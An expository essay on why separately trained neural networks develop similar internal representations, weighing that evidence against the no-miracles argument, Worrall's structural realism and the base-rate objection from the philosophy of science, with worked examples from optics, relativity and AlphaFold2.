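# Representational convergence across independently trained neural networks and the no-miracles argument

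## What recurs across networks, and what has been inferred from it

Representational convergence is the tendency of artificial neural networks to encode their inputs in similar ways even when they are trained separately. It is a topic in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Some researchers take the similarity as a sign that the networks have found real structure in the world. Their reasoning resembles the no-miracles argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's predictive success would be a miracle unless the theory were at least approximately true.

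Researchers often use "convergence" for two different things. The first is recurrence, the observation that similar features or representations appear in separately trained models, with no claim about why. The second is convergence in the strict sense, the stronger claim that representations grow more alike as models improve. A feature could recur in every network without any such trend.

### A layer with two neurons

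A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer, using weights that training adjusts. In a network that sorts photographs and has a layer of only two neurons, a photograph of a dog might produce the pair (3, 4) in that layer, a photograph of a car (4, −3), and a photograph of a dog leaning out of a car window (7, 1). Each pair is the network's representation of that photograph, which is the pattern of internal activity written as a vector. In real models, the vector has hundreds or thousands of entries.

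Neither neuron alone tracks anything a person would have a name for. But 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second gives 5, 0 and 5 for the three photographs, which tracks the dog. 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second gives 0, 5 and 5, which tracks the car. Each weighted combination is a direction in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A feature is the property that the network seems to encode along a direction, here the presence of a dog or a car.

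If we train the same network again from a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and often the order of the data, the three photographs might now produce (0, 5), (5, 0) and (5, 5). Every entry differs from the first run, but the inner products are the same. The inner product of two representations is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. In both networks it is 0 for dog and car, and 25 for either of them with the mixed photograph. The second set of vectors is the first set rotated. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, an essay on the debate, compares such cases to a melody that stays the same when the key changes.

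Real networks seem to encode more features than they have neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a single neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons. A network can fit in the extra features because an n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

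A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the features apart again. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0.$$

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant offset, the d's are the dictionary directions, and the a's measure how strongly each direction is present. Given (7, 1), an ideal SAE would return 5 of the dog direction, 5 of the car direction and nothing else. Once researchers have a dictionary for each of two models, they can look for matching entries.

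Olah and colleagues warn that correlation alone could make two different features look like the same one, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will fire on many of the same photographs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a stricter standard from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Under it, activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, removing that information hurts the network's performance, and patching the information in can make the network treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. A correlation between two models is evidence only about the first condition.

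### What "independently trained" leaves in common

The word "independent" suggests witnesses who have never spoken to each other. Separately trained networks are rarely that. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe modern training as a minimization, which one can write as

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\mathcal{L}(f, x)] + \mathcal{R}(f).$$

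The architecture determines a class of functions F, and training searches F for the function f that does best on the data D, as measured by the objective L. R stands for any added pressure toward simpler solutions, and the optimizer carries out the search. A new seed changes only where the search starts and perhaps the order in which the examples arrive.

Two language models from rival companies are usually both transformers trained to predict the next token of text on large parts of the same public web. A vision model and a language model differ more, in data and often in objective, but people took the photographs and wrote the text, largely about the same things.

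### Three claims about likeness

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed the universality hypothesis as one of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, so the hypothesis covers how networks compute as well as what they encode. They propose a demanding test, which is to characterize several features, show that those features and not just correlated ones form in many models, and then find the same pattern of weights between them. They called their evidence at the time anecdotal. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, they imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could catalogue across models. The hypothesis is only that features and circuits recur; it does not include a cause or require better models to be more alike.

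Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (PRH) is that as models grow and train on more data and more tasks, their representations become more alike, even between models of images and models of text. Huh and colleagues treat photographs and texts as projections of the same real world. They hold that the representations are converging on a shared statistical model of that world, by which they mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data. They distinguish this hypothesis from an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all well-performing networks represent the world alike, whether or not what they share reflects reality.

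"Alike" has an exact sense here. Huh and colleagues treat a representation as a function f that assigns a vector to every input, and they characterize it by its kernel, the table of all inner products between inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle.$$

Two models are aligned to the degree that their kernels agree. The two toy networks above have identical kernels. Huh and colleagues offer similarity scores as evidence and a proof for an idealized world, but both are separate from the claim itself.

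"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons for the trend toward convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Deep networks also favor simple fits, and this bias strengthens as they grow, which keeps large models from settling on different, needlessly complicated solutions.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, has the widest scope, since it covers humans and other learners as well as networks. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, split it into two parts. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, where an abstraction is a small summary that discards most of the detail of the system it describes. The second describes these abstractions mathematically, as functions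 of information that many separate parts of that system carry redundantly.

For example, any small patch of a rotating gear is enough to estimate its rate of rotation, while the thermal jiggling of one atom leaves no usable trace elsewhere. So different learners should track the rotation and ignore the atom. Jenner and colleagues add that the set of natural abstractions has to be roughly discrete. Otherwise learners could choose from a continuum of slightly different summaries, and one might track rotation and temperature while another tracked some arbitrary blend of the two. They liken the position to the philosophical view that natural kinds exist, meaning categories that follow the structure of nature rather than human convention, though Wentworth's abstractions can include artifacts such as cars.

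One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a third toy network has the same two features as the second but encodes the car ten times as strongly, so that the photographs produce (0, 5), (50, 0) and (50, 5). Both features have recurred, as universality requires. But the mixed photograph is now 5 units from the car and 50 from the dog, instead of 5 from each, so comparing kernels would show a large difference. The natural abstraction hypothesis could also be false even if networks' representations matched in every respect, if the match held only among systems that learn from human photographs and text.

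### The inference

The argument from recurrence to reality runs as follows.

1. Similar features, or similar representations as wholes, recur in networks that people trained separately.
2. This would be an astonishing coincidence unless the recurrence had a common cause.
3. The best candidate for the common cause is structure in the world, which reaches each network through its training data.
4. So the recurring features correspond to that structure.

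None of the works above states the argument in quite this form, and Huh and colleagues also give reasons based on tasks and model size. They do compare the PRH to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make a similar argument in *Natural Latents*. Because human languages work at all, networks contain structure people can interpret, and researchers can graft parts of one network onto another, they conclude that convergence of internal concepts is "the default outcome to at least a large extent". They then study mathematically when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's, assuming both agents make the same predictions about what they observe.

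Step 1 is a question of measurement. Step 2 is hard to deny, since training starts from random weights and a layer can encode the same information in endlessly many ways. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is an inference to the best explanation and so can be no stronger than its survey of the alternative explanations.

Step 4 also has a gap, because the thing in the world that causes a feature need not be what we would like the feature to represent. Olah and colleagues describe neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects when the background is out of focus. If every network trained on photographs had these neurons, the cause would lie in the world, but a good part of it would be the behavior of lenses.

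### Five candidate causes

At least five things could explain why separately trained networks look alike.

- Shared data. Models that train on overlapping collections of photographs and text will pick up the regularities of those collections, including quirks found nowhere else.
- Shared architecture and optimization. The lean toward simple solutions belongs here, since it is a property of the networks and how they learn. Huh and colleagues concede a social version of this cause: researchers often aim for human-like systems, and the designs that succeed are partly those that suit the available chips.
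- Shared objective. Networks that all have to tell a hundred kinds of dog apart, as classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection do, will all need features for dogs.
- The measuring instrument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and lie along directions. Two SAEs might return similar dictionaries partly because of what they are built to find. Similarity scores raise a related worry, since a score can be well above zero when two models have no real relation. The score in that case is the null baseline.
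- Structure in the world that would show up in different data.

The first three are part of the training setup, and an experimenter can change one while holding the others fixed. If a feature vanishes when only the architecture changes, the architecture was at least part of its cause. The last two are harder to test this way, for opposite reasons.

The instrument affects only how similar the networks appear. If it accounted for all of the observed similarity, step 1 would be false and there would be nothing to explain. Retraining the networks on other data might never reveal this, because the experimenter would use the same instrument for each new comparison. As a control, the experimenter can use the instrument to measure the similarity of networks that should have nothing in common, such as networks with random weights.

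Structure in the world reaches a network only through data, so for any single dataset, explaining the features by the world's structure or by the dataset itself leads to the same predictions. The two explanations differ about data the networks did not see. If the world's structure is responsible, networks trained on other data should form the same features. For example, if a collection of web photographs is full of one agency's watermark, every network trained on it may acquire a watermark feature, but networks trained on photographs without the watermark will not. A feature for the edges of objects should form again from photographs that other people took with other cameras for other purposes.

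It is hard to say how different the other data may be. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that a person with only a sense of smell would presumably form different abstractions from a sighted person in the same world. It conjectures that for any abstraction, one could build an observer whose senses prevent it from forming, and it interprets the natural abstraction hypothesis as tacitly assuming roughly similar senses. Huh and colleagues accept much the same limit when they write that models with access to fundamentally different information cannot arrive at the same representation. The fifth candidate therefore comes in degrees. Surviving a change of photographer is a weak test of a feature, and surviving a change from photographs to text is a stronger one, though in both cases people chose what to record.

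## The no-miracles argument and Worrall's limiting-case requirement

Philosophers of science developed the no-miracles argument (NMA) to defend scientific realism. A scientific realist believes that well-confirmed theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things such as electrons. An anti-realist can rely on the same theories' predictions without believing that electrons exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Bas van Fraassen revived the debate in 1980 with an anti-realism of this kind. On his view, accepting a theory requires believing only that it describes the observable world correctly.

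### A prediction that looks too good to be luck

Hilary Putnam gave the argument its name in 1975 by calling realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". J. J. C. Smart expressed the same idea with the phrase "cosmic coincidence" (Nyström 2025, *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*). Richard Boyd applied the argument to scientific method, arguing that realism explains why the method has worked across the history of science.

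Putnam and Boyd applied the no-miracles argument to science as a whole. Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, thinks this was a mistake, since sociology and dietetics have no successes that anyone would call miraculous. He says the argument has to be made one theory at a time, and his favorite example is the wave theory of light. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel proposed that light consists of waves in the ether, an elastic medium that fills all of space. Siméon Denis Poisson noticed that, if this were true, a small opaque disc in light from a point source should cast a shadow whose center is as bright as if the disc were not there. Waves from all around the rim travel the same distance to that point and so arrive in step. Fresnel had not suspected this, and most of his peers took it as a refutation. François Arago then did the experiment and found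 the predicted white spot.

For a single theory, the argument has these steps:

1. The theory entails a striking result, and the result turns out to be correct.
2. If the theory were not even approximately true, getting such a result exactly right would be an enormous coincidence.
3. We should not accept an enormous coincidence when a better explanation is available.
4. The approximate truth of the theory is a better explanation, and it has no serious competitor.
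5. So we have reason to think that the theory is approximately true.

The word "approximately" is necessary. Quantum mechanics and general relativity conflict, so even a committed realist should not think both are exactly right.

The argument is not deductively valid, and a construction by Harold Jeffreys makes this vivid. Suppose a theory has the equation y = 2x, and a surprising measurement at x = 3 gives y = 6, just as predicted. The equation y = 2x + 10(x − 3) fits that measurement equally well, but at x = 4 it gives 18 instead of 8. In general, any theory y = f(x) that gets a point x₀ right has infinitely many rivals of the form

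$$y = f(x) + (x - x_0)\,g(x),$$

where g can be almost anything. Worrall replies that nobody is impressed when a formula fits the point around which someone built it. The NMA applies only to theories that are unified and free of such patches. This is reasonable, but Worrall concedes that no one has managed to define unity in general, or to show that unified theories are likelier to be true.

The argument survives despite this because scientists reason the same way all the time. James Clerk Maxwell found that waves in the electromagnetic field travel at the speed of light. He concluded that light and electromagnetism share one medium, rather than that two media filling all of space happen to carry waves at exactly the same speed. Henri Poincaré saw the same reasoning in ordinary generalization. All of Tycho Brahe's observations of a planet lie on one ellipse, and we infer that the planet follows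 that ellipse, not that Tycho happened to observe it only when it was crossing the ellipse. An anti-realist who accepts Kepler's law based on those observations therefore already relies on something close to the NMA.

### Facts that went into building the theory

In Ptolemy's astronomy, each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose center travels around a larger circle. The theory reproduces the way planets sometimes seem to stop and move backward against the stars. No one would call it a miracle if the theory got this right without being true, because astronomers had set the sizes and speeds of the circles to fit observations of that same motion.

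This is an accommodated fact, meaning one used in building the theory, so the theory's agreement with it is no surprise. For example, the equation y = ax + b has two free parameters, a and b. Suppose we measure y = 3 at x = 1 and y = 5 at x = 2. The line y = 2x + 1 fits perfectly, but some line passes through any two points with different x values, so the fit is no evidence that the relationship is linear. If a third measurement at x = 10 gives y = 21, that is evidence, because fitting a and b to the first two points did not guarantee that the third would lie on the same line.

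Worrall counts a result as predictive success only if the theory yields a general type of phenomenon that its builders did not use in constructing it. The date of discovery does not matter. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, but Einstein did not adjust any parameter of general relativity to match the drift, so on this rule it counts as a prediction. The white spot also counts, since Fresnel had never thought of it.

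### The pessimistic induction

The best-known argument against realism, the pessimistic induction, draws on the history of science. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) attacks several realist claims, including that the terms of a mature theory refer to real things and that later theories preserve earlier ones as limiting cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, many past theories were successful even though, according to our current theories, their central terms refer to nothing. Our own theories are no different in kind, so we should expect our successors to discard them too, and we should not believe that they are even approximately true.

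Worrall's restriction on success removes most of the theories on Laudan's list. Ancient astronomers explained why the sun, planets and stars all appear to circle the earth in the same direction by supposing that they were embedded in rotating crystalline spheres, but the spheres led to no independent test. Caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, is a disputed case. Worrall doubts that the caloric theory ever made a genuine prediction, while the encyclopedia lists it as a mature theory with novel successes.

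Every version of the list includes the wave theory of light. Fresnel's theory is the best example for the NMA but also the worst problem for it, because the elastic ether it assumed does not exist. Worrall accepts that even a few such cases would defeat the argument, because an event that has happened several times is not a miracle.

Worrall rejects the crudest form of the induction, that nearly all past theories were false and so ours probably are too. Since the seventeenth century, scientists have believed that light has a finite speed, and nobody expects them to give up the idea that a water molecule has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The upheavals occur among the most fundamental theories. In mature science, each of these contradicts a predecessor that scientists once trusted for the same sort of reason they trust the current theory. The philosopher Peter Lipton answered that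 we now have better evidence than our predecessors did. Worrall compares this to believing that nobody will ever break the current 100-meter record because it is faster than the earlier ones.

### What Maxwell kept from Fresnel

In 1989 Worrall proposed a way to respect both arguments. It starts from what became of Fresnel's equations for reflection. When light strikes glass, some of it reflects and the rest passes through. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and let r be the corresponding angle inside the glass. I, R and X are the amplitudes, or sizes of the vibration, of the incoming, reflected and transmitted light. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, Fresnel's equation is

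$$\frac{R}{I} = -\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)},$$

and for light that vibrates in the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, it is

$$\frac{R}{I} = \frac{\tan(i-r)}{\tan(i+r)}.$$

Squaring the ratio gives the fraction of the light's energy that reflects.

Suppose the light arrives at 45 degrees and the glass has a refractive index n of 1.5. Since sin i = n sin r, the sine of r is 0.707/1.5 = 0.471 and r is about 28.1 degrees. The angles differ by 16.9 degrees and add up to 73.1 degrees. The first equation gives −0.303, whose square is 0.092. The second gives 0.092, whose square is 0.0085. So the glass reflects about 9.2% of the light that vibrates parallel to the surface and about 0.8% of the other kind.

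Fresnel reached the first equation by thinking about the ether. The ether on the two sides of the surface has to move together, so I + R = X. No energy may disappear either. If the ether is n² times as dense in the glass as in the air, as Fresnel supposed, this means that (I² − R²) cos i = nX² cos r. Dividing the energy equation by the first one leaves

$$(I - R)\cos i = n\,X\cos r,$$

and solving this together with I + R = X gives the result above.

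In Maxwell's theory, I, R and X are electric field strengths. The equation I + R = X now holds because the part of the electric field that runs along the surface must be the same on both sides, and the other equation holds because the same is true of the magnetic field. The rest of the algebra is unchanged, so it gives the same 9.2% and 0.8%. But nothing in Maxwell's derivation moves or has a density. Maxwell kept hoping to find a mechanical medium beneath the field, but later physicists treated the field as basic.

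The encyclopedia quotes Worrall's conclusion that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". Fresnel was completely wrong about what light is, but he was right that it depends on something vibrating at right angles to its direction of travel, and right about the equations the vibration obeys. Structural realism generalizes this into the view that successful theories get the relations among things right, even when they are wrong about what the things are. In *Structural Realism*, Votsis traces the idea to Poincaré, who had already used the survival of Fresnel's equations as evidence for it.

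Structural realism also fixes a weakness in the NMA. A theory's truth would explain its success, because a true theory has only true consequences. But an approximately true theory might have some wildly false consequences, so it is unclear why approximate truth should explain success. Structural realists can say exactly what they mean by approximate truth. Fresnel's theory is approximately true, from the standpoint of Maxwell's, in that its structure reappears there. Fresnel's equations alone are enough to derive the reflected intensities, so if the equations are right, those predictions must be right too.

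### Old equations as limits of new ones

Fresnel's equations survived the change of theory intact, and Worrall knows of no other scientific revolution in which this happened. More often, the old equations turn out to be slightly wrong. For these cases, Worrall relies on the correspondence principle. When an accepted theory fails, physicists require its replacement to yield the old theory as a limiting case, under conditions that match the area in which the old theory succeeded.

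Newton and Einstein provide the standard example. In Newton's mechanics the momentum of a body is mv, its mass times its velocity. In special relativity it is

$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where c is the speed of light. The two differ by the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At nine tenths of the speed of light the factor is 2.29, so Newton's value is less than half of the right one. At a tenth of the speed of light it is 1.005, and at a hundredth it is 1.00005. As v/c tends to zero the factor tends to 1, and Einstein's equation turns into Newton's. The earth moves around the sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, where the difference is five parts in a billion. Newton's successes all concerned slow bodies like this, so from Einstein's point of view it is no surprise that Newton's predictions about them were correct.

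The energy of motion is a less obvious case, because the two formulas do not even look alike. Newton's is ½mv². Einstein's is

$$mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}} - 1\right).$$

At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula gives 0.00500mc² and Einstein's gives 0.00504mc². At lower speeds they agree even better.

In 1989 Worrall wrote that the principle applies "purely at the mathematical level". The equations have to converge, even if their symbols stand for different things. For example, time is the same for everyone in Newton's theory but depends on the observer's motion in Einstein's, even at walking pace, where the effect is too small for an ordinary clock to detect. Worrall later added that the new theory must also tie its terms to observation in essentially the same way as the old one. Otherwise any two theories that happened to use the same formula would count as continuous,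 even if one was about light and the other about rabbit populations.

Laudan had argued that limiting cases cannot rescue realism about whole theories. For one theory to be a limit of another, the quantities in the old theory should have nearly the same values in the new one. Fresnel's ether had a density and an elasticity, but a theory without an ether has no such quantities for his values to approximate, so an ether mechanism cannot be a limiting case of it. For example, no choice of speed or scale gradually turns Maxwell's field into an elastic solid.

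Worrall accepts this and bases his position on it. An old equation can survive as a limiting case of a new one, but a mechanism can't, so the survival of the old equations supports belief in structure only. It isn't evidence that Fresnel was roughly right about the ether. Worrall then argues by optimistic induction that future theories will preserve the equations of our present ones, exactly or as limits, just as ours preserved those of the past.

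### The base-rate objection

Colin Howson argued in 2000 that the NMA is a simple error in probability. Nyström illustrates the error with a disease that one person in a thousand has. A test always detects the disease, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If we test a thousand people picked at random, we should expect one true positive and about fifty false ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. Dyck (2023) reports in *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* that the most common answer in psychological studies is 95%. People who give this answer ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is among everyone who might be tested.

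Now let T mean that a theory is approximately true and S that it is predictively successful. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(T \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(S \mid T)\,P(T) + P(S \mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T)}.$$

Suppose that true theories always succeed and that false ones succeed 5% of the time. If the prior probability of T is 0.001, its probability after the success is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.04995), or about 2%. If the prior is 0.2, it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), or about 83%. In both cases it would be remarkable for a false theory to succeed. The NMA uses that premise but has no premise about the prior. A realist could add that the prior is fairly high, but anti-realists deny this.

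Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, extend the charge to the pessimistic induction, building on an example by Peter Lewis. If 4 of 100 theories are true, and 80% of the true theories succeed but only 20% of the false ones do, we expect 3.2 successful true theories and 19.2 successful false ones. A historian would then find six successful false theories for every successful true one, even though success is a good sign of truth. Magnus and Callender think realists and anti-realists have talked past each other for so long because each side's argument depends on the base rate of true theories, which nobody knows.

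Worrall replies that theories do not have base rates. The incidence of a disease is a fact about a population, but Fresnel did not pick the wave theory at random from a population of theories. If the population is every possible rival to the theory, it includes all of Jeffreys's artificial curves, and there is no sensible way to say what share of them is true. If it contains only the rivals known at the time, the calculation becomes trivial. The rival in Fresnel's day was the particle theory of light, which implied that there would be no white spot, so Arago's experiment would have made the wave theory certain. That cannot be right either, since the true theory might be one that nobody has thought of yet. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, similarly argues that Howson's charge assumes random sampling from a population of theories, and scientists do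 not sample at random.

For Worrall, the argument is "ineliminably intuitive" and only makes realism the default until someone defeats it. This avoids the fallacy without replacing the calculation with a better one. But the strength of a default can't be measured, so Worrall cannot say how much a successful prediction should raise our confidence in a theory. Howson similarly complained in 2013 that without probabilities a realist lacks the tools to express what is good about realism.

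Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann took the opposite course in 2018 and looked for evidence about the prior. As Nyström explains, they agree that Howson's objection defeats an argument from one successful theory. But Putnam and Boyd began from the success of science, and how often theories in a field succeed is something we can observe. Let k be an upper limit on the chance that a false theory succeeds. It then follows from the rules of probability that

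$$P(T) \ge P(S) - k.$$

A skeptic who gives theories in a field a prior of 0.001, and who agrees that false theories succeed 5% of the time, should expect about 5.1% of the field's theories to succeed. If 24% do, at least one of those two figures is wrong. If k is 5%, the prior must be at least 0.19, and if true theories always succeed it is exactly 0.2, the prior that gave 83% above. The field's success rate only has to be about twice the rate for false theories for a successful theory to be more likely true than not.

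Magnus and Callender had already objected to the frequency version on the grounds that nobody can count or fairly sample the theories that scientists have considered in a field. Florian Boge asks why the record of older theories should be any evidence about a new one. We would not trust an unknown weather forecaster in ancient Greece just because some other forecasters there had done fairly well. Nyström defends the frequency version against Boge, and adds that a realist needs only a rough range for the success rate and can wait for more theories.

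A more serious difficulty is justifying the 5%. An anti-realist who learns that 24% of theories succeed can keep a low prior by concluding that false theories succeed more often than previously thought. Laudan's history is an argument for that conclusion. Dawid and Hartmann's result shows that the NMA is valid given a small k, but the small k is premise 2 in numerical form, and the result does not support that premise.

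### Selection as a rival explanation

Van Fraassen disputes premise 4 with an analogy to natural selection. Mice run from cats because the ones that did not run died out, and we can explain this without asking what a mouse believes about cats. Theories also compete, and "Only the successful theories survive", so on his account the success of current science is no miracle.

Worrall answers that this explains why scientists accepted the theory, not why it succeeds. He borrows an example from Lipton of a club that admits only people with red hair. The admission rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why a particular member, Ginger, has it, which is a matter of genes.

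Selection can explain why the theories we kept have succeeded so far, but not why they go on to predict new kinds of results. Suppose 1,024 people try to guess ten coin flips in a row. We should expect one of them to get all ten right, and selection fully explains that perfect record without giving us any reason to expect the person's eleventh guess to be right. If scientists kept theories only because they had been lucky so far, the theories should start to fail as soon as someone derived a new kind of result from them. But some years after the white spot, the wave theory also correctly predicted conical refraction, in which certain crystals spread a single ray into a cone.

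Van Fraassen says the surviving theories have latched on to actual regularities in nature, which would explain, without appeal to luck, why they go on working. This claim is weaker than realism, since a theory could be right about every observable regularity and wrong about what lies behind them. Worrall thinks it leaves the original puzzle unsolved. Physicists derive the white spot, two-slit interference and the strength of reflections from one set of assumptions about vibrations that nobody can see. If those assumptions are not even roughly right, it is strange that they keep leading to correct results in such different experiments. Van Fraassen does not feel obliged to explain this, and there is no neutral way to show that he is. The two sides disagree about which facts need explaining, and further experiments in optics would not settle that disagreement.

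### Newman's objection

Structural realism may claim almost nothing, a problem that ordinary realism does not have. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against an early version by Bertrand Russell. *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (Smithson, 2017) explains it with Ramsey sentences, which many structural realists use to say what they mean by structure. For example, a tiny theory might be that if a radium atom decays, a nearby Geiger counter clicks. Its Ramsey sentence replaces "radium atom" and "decays", the terms for unobservable things, with unnamed properties. The theory then becomes the claim that there are two properties such that, whenever something has both, a nearby Geiger counter clicks.

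The problem is that structural claims are too easy to satisfy. Suppose a theory's structural claim is that there are three unobservable things, that the first and second bear some relation to the third, and that the third bears some other relation to the first. In logic, a relation can be just a list of pairs. So we can take any three unobservable things, write down the pairs we need, call each list a relation, and the claim comes out true. Once the theory's observable consequences are correct, its structural part adds only that there are enough things in the world to fill the lists, which an anti-realist could easily accept.

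One could require the relations to be natural or to hold by physical necessity. Smithson doubts that a structural realist can adopt either requirement. Identifying the natural relations seems to depend on trusting the theory's description of its unobservable objects, which is the part of the theory that structural realists gave up. Claims about necessity have also often turned out to be wrong. Physicists once took Newton's law of gravitation to hold for any two massive bodies, but general relativity showed that it fails for extremely massive ones.

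Smithson answers that structural realists have always made a stronger claim. They believe in the structure of Fresnel's theory because of the NMA, so they believe in relations whose presence causally explains the white spot. An arbitrary list of pairs would not explain it. Their full claim, that certain relations have this structure and that the NMA supports the existence of those relations, is therefore not trivial.

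The answer shows that the position has content, but it makes that content depend on the NMA, so anyone who accepts the base-rate objection is left with the nearly empty claim. The answer also means that structural realists believe something about the unobservable world besides its structure, namely that it contains relations of the kind that can explain things. Smithson grants this and says that critics have taken the slogan "only structure" too literally.

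### Whether structure survives, and why

Worrall's answer to Laudan depends on structure surviving changes of theory. Worrall admits that the Fresnel–Maxwell case is "entirely unrepresentative", and Smithson points out that even in this case, Fresnel's equations fail for very intense light and hold only for certain kinds of material. These limits are compatible with the limiting-case requirement, under which the new theory must agree with the old one only where the old one was successful. But they mean that no one in Fresnel's time could have said exactly which claims would survive.

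Hindsight also makes continuity easier to find. The encyclopedia finds common structure even between the oxygen theory of combustion and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Both treat burning, breathing and the rusting of metals as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as the reverse. The observation is correct, but "structure" here means a classification of processes, whereas in optics it meant a set of equations. If structure can be whatever the two theories turn out to share, some structure will survive almost any change, and the claim that it always does is no longer interesting. Worrall guards against this by requiring equations and limits that one can calculate, which also makes his requirement hard to apply to sciences that have few equations.

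Old equations also reappear because physicists build new theories to yield them as limits. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Stathis Psillos's worry that keeping structure might be merely "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". General relativity contains a constant that fixes how strongly matter curves spacetime. Einstein set it by requiring the equations to agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak, which is partly why Newton's law reappears in the theory. By Worrall's own standard, this is an accommodated fact, like the backward motion of the planets in Ptolemy's theory.

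Worrall agrees that physicists impose the limiting-case requirement on purpose, but argues that theories built under it have later predicted things the old theories could not. General relativity gave the right orbit for Mercury and the right bending of starlight near the sun, and Einstein had used neither to set the theory's constant. It is hard to see why starting from Newton's equations would help if they had captured nothing real. This is a better argument than simply noting that old equations reappear in new theories, though a critic can reply that Newton's equations summarize an enormous amount of accurate data, and that any new theory would do well to start from that.

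The criticism applies less to optics. Maxwell's equations came from experiments with currents, magnets and electric charges, and nobody adjusted them to fit the reflection of light from glass. Hendrik Lorentz derived Fresnel's reflection equations from them in 1875, about a decade after Maxwell published the theory.

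## Carrying the argument over to neural networks

Several philosophers and interpretability researchers have argued that the success of neural networks, like the success of science, would be a miracle if the networks had got nothing right about the world. They argue this even though a trained network consists of numbers that nobody wrote down as claims about anything, whereas a scientific theory consists of statements that can be true or false.

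### From a network's success to its accuracy

Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel published the most detailed version of the argument in 2024. Their main example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet made public. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

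The three philosophers accept the base-rate objection to arguments from a single success, so they build on the version of the NMA that uses success rates. Take any AI system that scientists use for prediction. Let S mean that it succeeds, R that it accurately represents the things its task is about, and F that a certain share of such systems have succeeded so far. The argument is then:

1. P(S | R and F) is high.
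2. P(S | not R and F) is low.
3. So P(R | S and F) is high.

As with theories, the conclusion follows only if the share in F is comfortably above the rate at which inaccurate systems succeed.

The argument concerns accuracy rather than truth because a map, for example, is neither true nor false but can still show the length of the Nile correctly. It is harder to explain how a network could represent anything at all. Philosophers use "represent" more strictly than engineers do, since they require a state to be about the thing it represents. Ronald Giere held that a scientific model is about its target only because scientists intend it to be. He argued that similarity is not enough, because the target also resembles the model and everything resembles everything else in some respect. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel reply that brain states are about things without anyone intending it, and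 that the leading naturalistic theories of how this works would apply to networks too.

They also credit success to the whole predictive apparatus rather than to one theory inside it. When Urbain Le Verrier worked out in 1846 where to look for Neptune, he used Newton's law of gravitation, but also a simplified model of the solar system and the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets that is far from true in general. Crediting the whole apparatus makes the argument easier to defend but less useful to anyone interested in features. Even if AlphaFold2 is accurate on the whole, any one feature inside it could, like the Titius–Bode law, contribute to a successful prediction without being true in general.

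To support premise 2, they argue that AlphaFold2 would be unlikely to predict so well if it systematically misrepresented proteins, perhaps by breaking geometric rules that every physical structure obeys. But a system can be wrong in less drastic ways. Sullivan, a philosopher who writes about what machine learning models represent, notes that these models may rely on loose correlations instead of causal relationships. Such a system's success depends on whether the correlations still hold in the test.

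Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel claim only that their argument is as good as the NMA for theories, not that it is sound. They allow that an anti-realist might find the AI version absurd and count that against the original.

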